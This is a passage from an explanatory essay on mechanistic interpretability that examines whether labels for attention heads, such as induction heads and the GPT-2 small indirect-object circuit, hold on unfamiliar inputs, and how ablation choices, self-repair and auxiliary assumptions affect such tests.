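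To interpret a head like this, researchers often reduce its queries and keys to a few dimensions that they can plot. Friedman and colleagues put the reduced versions back into the model and compared its predictions with the original's. With four dimensions, the predictions agreed nearly 100 percent of the time on strings with familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original model remained almost perfect, but the reduced model often gave different answers. They also tried a simpler change, moving all of the head's attention to the token with the highest weight. This noticeably changed the predictions only on strings nested more deeply than in training, where it made the model slightly more accurate than the original.

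They found a similar gap in larger models that they trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. One head in these models appeared to be an induction head. They reduced its queries and keys to 16 dimensions and compared the reduced model with the original on names that had appeared earlier in the code, counting only cases the original got right. The two agreed in 75 percent of cases in Java, and in as few as 61 percent in the other languages.

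Induction still worked in the new languages here. The original model completed the names correctly, but the simplified description of the head no longer matched it. A description can therefore fail on new inputs because it leaves out details that matter for them, even when the general claim about the head's function is true. The gap also depends on the kind of change. Friedman and colleagues found no clear gap when they tested Java functions with deeper nesting.

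Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested prediction more directly. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of a single kind of bracket. Every string in the training data either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could get all of them right either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The two rules give different answers on the test strings. For example, "())(" has two opening and two closing brackets, so a model that counts will accept it and a model that checks nesting will reject it.

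Some models had heads that, at the end of a string, attended either mostly to nesting violations or mostly to the other positions. A position is a violation if the string up to and including it has more closing brackets than opening ones. In "())(" only the third bracket is a violation. Li and colleagues looked for such heads using only strings like those in training, and expected a model that had one to apply the nesting rule to the test strings.

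Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96 percent gave the nesting rule's answer on more than half of the test strings. But only 68 percent of all the models that did so had such a head, so its absence was less informative than its presence.

Li and colleagues also tested the prediction on held-out models. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a randomly chosen model that followed the nesting rule above one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicting from the presence of a head scored 0.85. A predictor that used only the model's depth, its width and one training setting did better, at 0.95. But when the held-out models had a combination of depth and training setting that this predictor hadn't been fitted on, its score fell to 0.54, while the heads scored 0.73. Looking inside the model was therefore most useful in unfamiliar conditions.

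The heads did not always help the model apply the rule that they predicted. Of the two main types, violation-detecting heads attend to violations in every string that contains them, while sign-matching heads attend to violations only when the string ends on one, and otherwise attend to the other positions. Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens and measured the change on the test strings. Models whose heads were violation-detecting on those strings became worse at applying the nesting rule, but models whose heads were sign-matching on them became better at it, so the attention in these models had been making it harder for them to apply the rule.

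Labels for individual heads also failed on the new strings. All the test strings end with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so none ends on a violation, and a sign-matching head should attend to the non-violations. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings consistently attended to the violations instead. For those heads, the label is false on the test strings even though its trigger was present. The presence of a head still predicted what the whole model would do, so correctly predicting a model's behaviour is poor evidence that a claim about a particular head is true.

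Another group of models supports Olah's worry about narrow evidence. Eighteen of the one-layer models judged the test strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have relied on this rule for ordinary strings, because they were at least 99 percent accurate on those and the rule misjudges half of the unacceptable ones. Their answers to ordinary strings therefore couldn't have revealed the rule. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from an earlier stage of training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on ordinary strings.

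Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 models that turn English statements into questions. A model should turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front will begin with "Doesn't". Models with a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary on ordinary sentences were again more likely to apply the correct rule on harder ones, but ablating these heads barely changed the models' behaviour. Both studies tested small models on a choice between rules that the researchers had set up in advance. They also compared many models trained for the same task, which is rarely possible with large language models.

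Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer correctly after they altered a prompt, for example by adding typos, rewording it or changing the language of the names. The altered prompts are unlike the ones they used to identify the mechanism, but many would not be especially strange as ordinary text.

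Their most successful method uses patching. On the IOI task, the model must work out whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence, and part of its running state carries that information.

1. The researchers locate that part using prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. They run the model on a new prompt and record what the same part contains.
3. They insert the recorded values into several of the original prompts, one at a time. If the new prompt's answer was the second name, the model should now give the second name in each of them.
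4. The more reliably it does, the more likely they judge its answer to the new prompt to be correct.

Changing the language of the names reduced the model's accuracy on the IOI task from 98 to 83 percent. On the ranking measure described above, the method scored 0.997 at separating correct from incorrect answers, compared with 0.767 for the probability the model assigned to its answer. The method was the best in eight of the ten altered settings, but it did worse where the researchers knew less about the mechanism. On familiar prompts from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it did no better than the model's confidence.

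The result supports a weaker version of the claim that understanding a mechanism lets researchers predict behaviour on new inputs. Huang and colleagues had to run the model on each new prompt and look inside it, so they were checking whether a known mechanism was working in that case. They could not have predicted from a label such as "name mover" alone which altered prompts the model would get wrong. They also studied the running state, to which many heads contribute, rather than individual heads.

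Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role were the most reliable predictors, while some of the patterns that Li and colleagues relied on worked against the behaviour they predicted. The two results are probably compatible, because Li and colleagues compared many models, whereas Huang and colleagues compared prompts within one model. A side effect of learning a rule can reveal which models learned it, but within one model, the answer to a prompt depends on whether the parts that produce it are working.

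### Labels with no stated limits

A label that mentions no limits doesn't necessarily apply to every input. People often leave out the range of a general statement because they don't know it or think it obvious. The philosopher James Woodward argues that a generalisation can explain things even if it holds only for a limited range of changes. For example, the extension of a spring is proportional to the force on it, until the force is large enough to deform the spring. The rule still explains how far the spring stretches under smaller forces, because it correctly describes how far a different small force would have stretched it.

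By this standard, a claim about name movers can explain GPT-2 small's answers on IOI sentences even if it fails on acronyms. It must correctly predict what would happen if an experimenter changed the names or their order, but it need not cover random tokens. Li and colleagues similarly compare interpretability with engineering, where a well-understood instrument comes with tolerances that specify where it may fail. They would like interpretability to supply the same for AI models.

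A claim with a limited range can still explain something, but someone who relies on the label for a new kind of text needs to know roughly where it stops holding, just as someone using a spring needs to know roughly where the rule stops working. If researchers don't state a range, the fairest default is probably text like the model's training data, because most readers will take a bare statement such as "head 2.6 is a previous-token head" to describe the head's normal behaviour. Under this default, the result on the Pile counts against the unqualified label, while a failure on random strings would not.

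### Failure or malfunction

Even when a label is meant to cover an input, a head that doesn't do what the label says on that input might be malfunctioning, and the label might still be correct. Philosophers of biology disagree about what a function is, and two of their accounts differ on whether such a failure is a malfunction or shows that the label is wrong.

For Ruth Millikan, a part's function is roughly the effect for which selection preserved it. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Training resembles selection because it keeps weight changes that improve predictions on the training text. If training preserved a head because it did induction, induction is the head's function on this view, and the head malfunctions when it fails to do induction on a bizarre input.

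Robert Cummins defines a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of the system containing it. By this definition, if the head contributes nothing to how the model handles the bizarre input, it has no function there, regardless of its history. A claim that it has the same function on all inputs is then false.

Olah argued in the exchange that an impartial account of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model includes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … in bay". We can call one correct and the other a bug only by referring to the training text or some other standard.

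Calling a head's failure on new text a malfunction protects the label but makes it much less useful for prediction. On Millikan's account, a part can have a function that it rarely performs. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, for example, though that is their function. A head's behaviour on new inputs then does little to refute a claim about its function, but the claim also gives little basis for predicting that behaviour. The defence also needs evidence about training, such as tracing induction heads to the examples that promoted them, and most papers that label heads provide none.

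Li and colleagues suggest that the sign-matching heads are either by-products of learning the nesting rule or parts that malfunction on the test strings. In Millikan's sense, the heads have a function only if they are malfunctioning parts, because training doesn't preserve a by-product for its own effects. On Cummins's account, this difference in origin doesn't matter. The heads interfere with the nesting rule on the test strings in either case, and a forecast of the model's behaviour has to take that into account.

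### Unusual inputs as support for a claim

Researchers also use unusual inputs to support claims about heads, as when they test induction heads on random tokens. If failure on such inputs is weak evidence against a claim about ordinary text, success on them may also be weak evidence for it.

Testing a head on random tokens separates induction from a preference for plausible continuations. But Variengien, in *Some common confusion about induction heads*, suspects that some heads do complicated processing on natural text and fall back on induction when nothing else applies. Random strings lack the grammar, topics and word associations such a head would normally use, so repetition is almost the only pattern left.

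A dedicated induction head and a head with this fallback would both score highly on the random-token tests, so a high score can't favour either explanation, however many strings the researcher tries. Variengien offers the fallback as an untested suspicion, but some known heads fit it. Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass the random-token tests and also follow a sentence's translation word by word when a text gives it in several languages, even when the word order changes. Name mover 9.9 also fits, because it behaves differently on IOI sentences.

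Friedman and colleagues describe a parallel in neuroscience. Early research on the retina used simple stimuli such as bars and grids. Later work with natural scenes revealed, among other things, neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Researchers could not have learned what those neurons do by using only the simple stimuli.

Low induction scores on random tokens are also hard to interpret. In the comments on *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a reader asked whether some heads might do something like induction on natural text but stay inactive on random strings. The author had no firm answer but reported a related experiment on GPT-2 small. The experimenters replaced the distant part of a head's input text with text from another document and measured how much worse the model became at using context. Some heads mattered a good deal by this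 measure despite low induction scores. It was unclear what those heads did, so they may or may not behave as the reader suggested.

One remedy is to measure induction on natural text as well. Luger and colleagues do this by averaging a head's attention over the places in a standard dataset where literal copying would be possible. A high score there is evidence against the fallback explanation, because natural text gives the head other patterns to use. But only the random strings can rule out a preference for plausible continuations as the explanation. A head that scores well on both kinds of text is therefore a much better candidate for an induction head than one that scores well on only one.

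Luger and colleagues also studied the head in Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory" to a word carrying information about Zambia. Its behaviour was clear on artificial sentences but unclear on natural text. The examples where it was most active were mainly about places, with some about people and teams, but the attention patterns didn't make its function obvious. In one passage it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", although he is best known as a Net, so it didn't seem to connect players to their teams.

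The researchers began writing their own sentences, each with one item that didn't belong. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi and not to Modrić, though only Modrić had played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country listed outside Europe. They called this same-set suppression, because the head appears to reduce its attention to members of the set that the current word names.

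To test this systematically, they generated 185 sentences in which five cities were listed as being in one named country, although one was foreign. At the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others in 98 percent of the sentences. If membership made no difference, this should happen in about 20 percent of them. The sentences are grammatical English, so they are much closer to the training text than random tokens are, but they are false and all follow one template.

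Luger and colleagues found an explanation in the QK circuit. For each country and city, they computed the head's query or key and subtracted the average over all countries or cities. They then measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and 0.01 between a country and foreign cities. In the running state that the head reads, the average similarity between a country and its own cities was 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign. The head favors the foreign city because it lowers the scores of the country's own cities, rather than because it raises the foreign city's score.

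The behaviour and the geometry both strongly support the claim that this head suppresses members of the same set on sentences of this kind. But when the researchers returned to natural text, many examples did not clearly fit. Some weren't about places at all. In others, the head attended between places that were all in the same region, and none stood out. For many more, the researchers would have had to look more closely to decide whether they fit.

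The passage about Zambia partly fit. Besides replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the researchers tried Lusaka, the Zambian capital, and the attention again almost disappeared, at 0.10. With the other African countries it mostly stayed well above that, with a median of 0.27. But the head now attended *from* the item that didn't belong, whereas in the artificial sentences it had attended *to* that item. This didn't surprise Luger and colleagues, because they regard the artificial sentences as one narrow case of a broader behaviour.

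They describe same-set suppression as only part of what the head does, even in the examples about places. Their results contradict the claim that suppressing same-set cities is all the head does with places. The results don't yet settle whether that claim is too narrow, with the city sentences as a special case of some wider operation, or incomplete, with the head also doing something unrelated. The 98 percent figure doesn't settle this either, because it measures how reliably the head suppresses same-set cities when a sentence calls for it. Nobody has measured how much of the head's activity on ordinary text consists of that suppression.

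## Which assumption is at fault when a prediction fails

A prediction derived from a claim about a head also depends on other assumptions. Suppose the claim is that H is an induction head, and the prediction is that ablating it will make repeated text harder for the model to predict. This follows only if a repeated word is the same token both times, if the ablation removes the head's contribution and nothing else, and if no other head takes over. When the prediction fails, one of these assumptions may be false and the claim may still be true.

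The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906. He argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because physicists need a whole body of theory, including the theory of their instruments, to work out what they should observe. If $H$ is the claim, $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are the auxiliary assumptions and $O$ is the predicted observation, then

$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow O, \qquad \neg O, \qquad \text{therefore} \quad \neg(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n).$$

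At least one member of the set is false, but the argument doesn't identify which.

A failed prediction can still count much more heavily against one of the statements it relied on than against another. Suppose a researcher is 80 percent confident in a claim and 60 percent confident in the one doubtful assumption, and treats the two as independent. Suppose the prediction can't fail if both are true and is equally likely to fail in every other case. After a failure, confidence in the claim should drop to 62 percent and confidence in the assumption to 23 percent. But if the researcher had checked the assumption beforehand and become 95 percent confident in it, the same failure would reduce confidence in the claim from 80 to 17 percent.

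Five assumptions matter in most tests of heads.

| Assumption | How it can be false | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is present as the model represents it | The tokenizer splits a repeated word differently the second time | Inspect the tokens, then patch in a version without the trigger and see what changes |
| The model shows the behaviour on this input | The model fails the task, so the head may have nothing to contribute to | Score the unmodified model on each prompt |
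| The intervention leaves the model in a normal state | The replacement is a value the head never produces | Repeat the test with another kind of replacement |
| No other component compensates | A later head does the ablated head's work | Hold later components at their original values and ablate again |
| The metric measures the claimed effect | The head raises two candidate answers equally, and the metric is the difference between them | Measure the head's contribution to each answer |

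The check on the trigger includes patching because a probe can mislead. *Detection Without Suppression* followed models as they learned the IOI task, in which "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Partway through training, accuracy fell below chance before recovering. During this dip, Pythia-160M was right 41 percent of the time, although a linear probe at the second "John" detected the repetition with 99 percent accuracy. A probe on a randomly initialised model reached about 89 percent, so the 99 percent result does not by itself prove that the trained model had registered the repeated name.

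Patching gave better evidence. The experimenters replaced the second "John" with a name that wasn't a repeat and measured the change in the logit difference, which is the correct name's score minus the other name's. The logit difference rose by 0.94 during the dip and fell by 4.13 after the recovery, so the repetition had made the answer worse during the dip and better after the recovery. If a head had failed to suppress "John" during the dip, we therefore couldn't have explained the failure by saying that the model hadn't registered the repetition.

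### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit for this task in GPT-2 small is probably the most studied circuit in a language model, and tests of it have run into all five assumptions. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed that the model implements a three-step algorithm:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
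3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They worked backwards from the output with path patching and found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write its position into the running state. Induction heads supply the same information by attending to the token after the first "John", with the help of previous-token heads.
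- S-inhibition heads, named after the subject of the sentence, act at the final "to". They attend to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John".
- Name movers, which copy the remaining name to the output, also act at the final "to".
- Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to.
- Backup name movers take over the copying when an experimenter removes the regular name movers.

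The evidence for these roles is stronger than attention patterns alone would provide. On average, the three name movers put 59 percent of their attention on the correct name. When Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Patching the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers' queries moved attention back towards the first "John".

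The S-inhibition heads relied mainly on position. Altering the position information from the duplicate-token and induction heads caused at least 88 percent of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads themselves caused. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8 percent of the effect of patching those heads.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by isolating it. They kept the output of each of its 26 heads only at the positions where that head has a role, such as the second "John" for a duplicate-token head. They replaced all other head outputs with averages from prompts with three different names, none of them repeated. The isolated circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the whole model's 3.56, so it recovered 87 percent of the model's performance.

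### Prompts that repeat both names

If "Mary" also occurs twice, step 2 of the algorithm removes both names and leaves nothing to output. Wang and colleagues used this to write harder prompts, for example by inserting "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence alone wasn't responsible.

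The model got worse where it was expected to from the algorithm. But a model that removed both names and had no other way to choose would be right about half the time, and this one was still right about 77 percent of the time.

In 2024, another group of researchers ran both the model and the isolated circuit on prompts like these. The indirect object appears twice in the variant they called DoubleIO and three times in TripleIO. The researchers measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so a score of 1 means the two differences are equal.

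| | Standard prompts | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, whole model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Logit difference, isolated circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

A circuit that implements the algorithm should fail on both variants. The circuit instead did better than the model it came from, and on TripleIO it did slightly better than on standard prompts. The researchers attributed this to a mechanism they called S2 hacking, where S2 is the second occurrence of the subject.

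1. The circuit includes duplicate-token and induction heads only at S2, the second "John".
2. The same heads also run at the second "Mary" in the whole model, but that position isn't part of the circuit, so the ablation replaces their output there with an average.
3. The average comes from prompts without repeated names, so it contains no sign that "Mary" is a repeat.
4. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive information about only one repeated name, "John", and the name movers copy "Mary".

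The circuit gives the right answer because the paths outside it are ablated. Treating its correct answers as evidence that the mechanism works on new prompts assumes that the ablated paths carried nothing relevant, which is false. Duhem's point therefore applies to successful predictions as well as failed ones.

S2 hacking explains why the circuit does better than the model, but not why the whole model, which has information about both names, still usually chooses correctly. Wang and colleagues noticed that on such prompts the S-inhibition heads attend to both the second "Mary" and the second "John", and left this for later work.

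A small experiment published online compared prompts such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with versions that said "Cedar Park", in 128 matched pairs. The duplicate-token heads attended from the second "Mary" to the first with an average weight of about 0.55, compared with almost nothing from "Cedar". Yet the logit difference fell by only 0.23 on average, and accuracy fell from 95.4 to 94.5 percent. The S-inhibition heads mostly continued to attend to the second "John". The experiment included no patching, so it is unclear why they did, but the result rules out the explanation that the model failed to detect the second "Mary".

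### Different verdicts on the algorithm, the heads and the circuit

The algorithm gives the right answer on the original prompts, and none of these results contradicts that. But it is too broad as a general description of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. A name occurred twice, which should have triggered the algorithm, but the model did not reliably remove that name. It is also hard to blame this failure on an intervention, because the researchers observed it in the unmodified model.

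The rule "remove the subject of the last clause" fits the original prompts equally well. This would explain why the model is usually right when both names occur twice. But under this rule, extra mentions of "Mary" should make no difference, and in TripleIO they reduced the logit difference by about two-thirds. GPT-2 small seems to use repetition along with something else, perhaps a bias toward the position where the last subject usually appears.

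The claims about individual heads held up better. In the "Mary Park" prompts, the duplicate-token heads detected the repeated name, and the name movers still attended mostly to the correct name. The 2024 researchers looked for the circuit on their own variants and found the same heads in use, with some additional connections into them.

Whether the evidence refutes the claim about the S-inhibition heads depends on how the claim is worded. Wang and colleagues describe the heads as removing duplicated tokens from the name movers' attention, which is too broad if the heads barely reduce attention to a duplicated "Mary". The evidence so far has not refuted the narrower claim that the heads attend to the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to "John".

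These roles are averages over many prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt and finds that GPT-2 small's circuits form distinct clusters according to whether the subject or the indirect object comes first. A head might therefore matter more for one order than the other, and an average over both would hide the difference. In a Pythia model, the circuits vary more with the wording. The paper traces circuits only for prompts that the model answers correctly, so its results don't show whether the heads behave differently when the model is wrong.

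The isolated circuit does worst as an account of the model. On TripleIO, its preference for the correct name is 2.6 times the model's. Someone defending it could reply that the original prompts contain no second "Mary", so Wang and colleagues never claimed that the heads they left out at that position were irrelevant. That defence is fair, but it means that these prompts don't test the original claim, so the circuit's correct answers on them can't be used as evidence that it generalises.

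Wang and colleagues themselves reported that the circuit was also incomplete on the original prompts. They removed the same set of heads from both the circuit and the model and compared the resulting logit differences. These stayed close for randomly chosen sets. For sets chosen to maximize the gap between them, it reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 640 of the paper's 60,000 IOI prompts. A circuit could prefer the correct name on all 640 and still agree with the model on nearly 99 percent of the prompts, so a high average is very weak evidence that a circuit reproduces these mistakes. The paper considers 3,574 possible additions to the published circuit, each a head at a position where the circuit doesn't already include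 it. S2 hacking suggests that leaving out such positions can matter a great deal.

### Whether the model does the task, and how to score it

A missing behaviour can't be blamed on a head until someone has checked that the unmodified model shows that behaviour. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts, varying the object that one person gives the other. The model failed on 42 of 45 prompts when the object was "the keys", and on 19 of 255 prompts with the other seven objects. Researchers usually treat these objects as interchangeable, but a test with many prompts about keys would have given a very different impression of the circuit.

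Moghadasi and Ghaderi reported an overall accuracy of 79.7 percent, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 99.3 percent, but the two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues compared the scores of the two names and counted a success if the correct one was higher. Moghadasi and Ghaderi required the first word the model generated to be the correct name. A model that continued "gave the keys to" with "the" would fail this test even if it scored "Mary" far above "John". A name mover could still have copied "Mary" as claimed. A researcher would have to check how much the head contributed to the score of "Mary" before counting such a prompt as evidence against the claim.

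The logit difference also has a weakness, since it doesn't change when a head raises both names' logits equally. And a good average score doesn't guarantee that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. But when they removed whole classes of heads from both the simpler circuit and the model, the circuit performed much worse.

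In patching, the result also depends on the comparison prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows this for the induction heads in the IOI circuit. If the comparison prompt has three different names, no name is repeated, so patching from it removes the repetition these heads detect. Head 5.5 then ranks second among all heads. A common alternative, symmetric token replacement, exchanges tokens for similar ones. With those prompts, a standard measure of a head's effect would leave all four of the circuit's induction heads out of the top 26, because their contribution comes almost entirely from interactions with other components, which barely show up in this comparison. A researcher who used only those prompts might have concluded that the induction heads play no part in the task.

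### What an ablation puts in a head's place

Two ablations of the same head can give opposite results, as in a hobbyist's 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The hobbyist had trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's running state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active at the second occurrence of a word or phrase. To find which head produced it, the hobbyist ablated the heads in the feature's layer one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences with a repeated token.

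| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation suggested that head 3 drives the feature, and the author had half-written a report saying so before trying mean ablation. With mean ablation, no head seemed to drive it. This disagreement involved one feature in one layer, and the author didn't try resampling, so it doesn't show how often the methods disagree. They don't always conflict, since another feature fell by about 30 percent under both methods when the author ablated head 6.

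The disagreement may arise because zero ablation can put the model in an abnormal state. Wang and colleagues avoided the method because it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. But an average can preserve information that the experimenter meant to remove. Every sequence in the Gemma experiment contained a repeated token, so head 3's average output could still signal a repetition. Mean ablation would then remove only what varies between sequences, such as which token was repeated. Wang and colleagues anticipated this problem and averaged over prompts with three different names, because an average over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. Repeating the Gemma test with averages from sequences without repeated tokens would help to decide whether head 3 drives the feature.

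Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the common methods on a single scale. They study models that judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. Suppose a component has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, and an experimenter sets it to $v$. The dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}.$$

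Leaving the component alone gives a dose of 1, and swapping in the partner's value gives −1. A dose of 0 puts the component at the midpoint, where it favours neither answer. If the component's own value $a$ is 6 and the partner's value $a'$ is 2, the midpoint is 4. Setting the component to zero then gives a dose of −2, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer harder than the false statement would. Replacing it with a dataset average of 3 gives −0.5. For another pair, with values of 1 and −1, setting the component to zero gives a dose of 0. Zeroing a component can therefore have quite different effects on different prompts.

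Ablation also changes the size of the running state, which the model rescales before computing its output scores. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied the tokens where a head in Pythia-160M did most to raise the correct token's score. The rescaling amplified what remained in 100 percent of cases after zero ablation, 99 percent after mean ablation and 91 percent after resampling. For some heads, zero ablation raised the correct token's score even though the head had been supporting it. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or keeping the scaling factor fixed while ablating. If several kinds of replacement gave similar results, an abnormal internal state would also be a less likely explanation.

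### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They repeated the path patching on the ablated model instead of concluding that name movers don't move names, and found other heads now affecting the output directly. They called eight of these backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names equally, and two favoured the subject.

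This kind of compensation is called self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They ablated whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements. When they ablated middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70 percent of the resulting drop in the score of the model's top answer.

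McGrath and colleagues distinguish two effects of a component. Its direct effect is what it adds to the output scores while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is the change in the output when later components are free to respond, and this is what an ordinary ablation measures. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between them:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

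where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of "Mary" and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

A null result from ablation contradicts the claim that the model needs a head, but not the claim that the head raises the score of "Mary". The second claim is about the head's direct effect, which can be large even when the total effect is close to zero.

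Self-repair can also happen without another head taking over. Suppose a name mover adds 1.0 to the score of "Mary", and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the name mover also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found individual neurons that behave like this. A head in GPT-2 small that suppresses tokens the model is already predicting has a similar effect. The rescaling of the running state also contributes, and Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that it offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect.

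Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on a million tokens of ordinary training text and found self-repair in several families of models. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

Ahmad and colleagues disagree. On their account, the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated one in the normal model, in proportion to its signal, and an ablation merely releases them. If so, a component's contribution should follow a straight line as the dose changes:

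$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A component that opposes the ablated one has a negative slope $\gamma$. A dormant backup should stay flat until the signal is weak enough, then switch on.

They found slopes reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 components in four models, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the components' contributions at other doses fairly well. On GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all with negative slopes. This is good evidence against dormant backups in these cases. It doesn't yet explain the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw on ordinary text, because the main experiments cover one kind of question and components chosen for their connection to words about truth. The lines also hold only within the natural range of doses.

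The dispute affects the label "backup name mover", which literally means a head that moves names only when the regular name movers are missing. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads also move names on more general text with nothing ablated, so the literal meaning is too narrow. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, some of these heads may also reduce the intact model's preference for the correct name on IOI prompts.

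A researcher who suspects compensation can compare what each later component adds to the output before and after the ablation. They can also hold the later components at their original values during the ablation. If compensation was hiding the effect, it should then reappear. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ablates heads jointly to find the ones that compensate for each other, and uses the eight documented backups to test the method.

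Without such a check, "another head compensated" is only a guess, and sometimes a poor one. Rushing and Nanda note anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be subject to self-repair. This makes compensation a less convincing explanation for why, as *Reading Without a Reader* reports, removing the top induction head in the GPT-2 models had only a weak effect. Several induction heads may already have been doing the same work, with none of them changing its behaviour after the ablation.

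### When a defender blames an assumption

If a faulty assumption might explain any failed prediction, it may seem that nobody ever has to give up a claim about a head. Someone who believes that H is an induction head can blame one failure on compensation, the next on an unnatural ablation and a third on the tokenizer.

Astronomers have faced the same choice. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit in the nineteenth century, they kept Newton's theory and blamed the assumption that they knew of all the planets. They calculated where an unknown planet should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune there. They later explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, was never found, and Newton's theory turned out to be at fault. The two explanations had the same form, and astronomers could distinguish them only by an independent search for the planets.

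If a prediction about a head fails, an explanation that defends the original claim should have some consequence besides that failure. If a later head compensated, its contribution should change after the ablation, and preventing that change should restore the expected effect. If zero ablation put the model in an abnormal state, a milder replacement for the head's output should give a different result. If the model didn't detect the trigger, patching the trigger away should make no difference. If the consequence doesn't appear, the explanation fails and the claim becomes more doubtful. If nobody has checked for it, the claim shouldn't be called refuted, but it hasn't passed a test either.

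Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested an excuse of this kind for GPT-2 small's failures on prompts about keys. The model has a feature associated with cryptographic keys, which was strongly active on these prompts and almost inactive on the rest. They first supposed that it interfered with the later steps of the IOI computation. Someone defending the circuit could have accepted this, since it would mean that the heads worked normally until something unrelated disrupted them. If that were right, removing the feature should have restored the correct answers, but accuracy on those prompts fell from 6.7 to 4.4 percent. With other random samples of prompts, the model still failed on at least 75 percent of those about keys, but the feature was the strongest correlate of failure in only one sample out of five. They dropped the explanation, and the reason for the failures is still unknown.

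## One broad function or several unrelated ones

A sound test can show that a head does what its label describes and also something the label leaves out, without showing whether the two behaviours are related. The label is too narrow if one broader function covers both behaviours, and incomplete if they are unrelated. A researcher can keep an incomplete label and add a second one, because the new behaviour gives no reason to change any prediction about the old one. A broader function, however, may imply different predictions even for the inputs on which the narrow label seemed to work.

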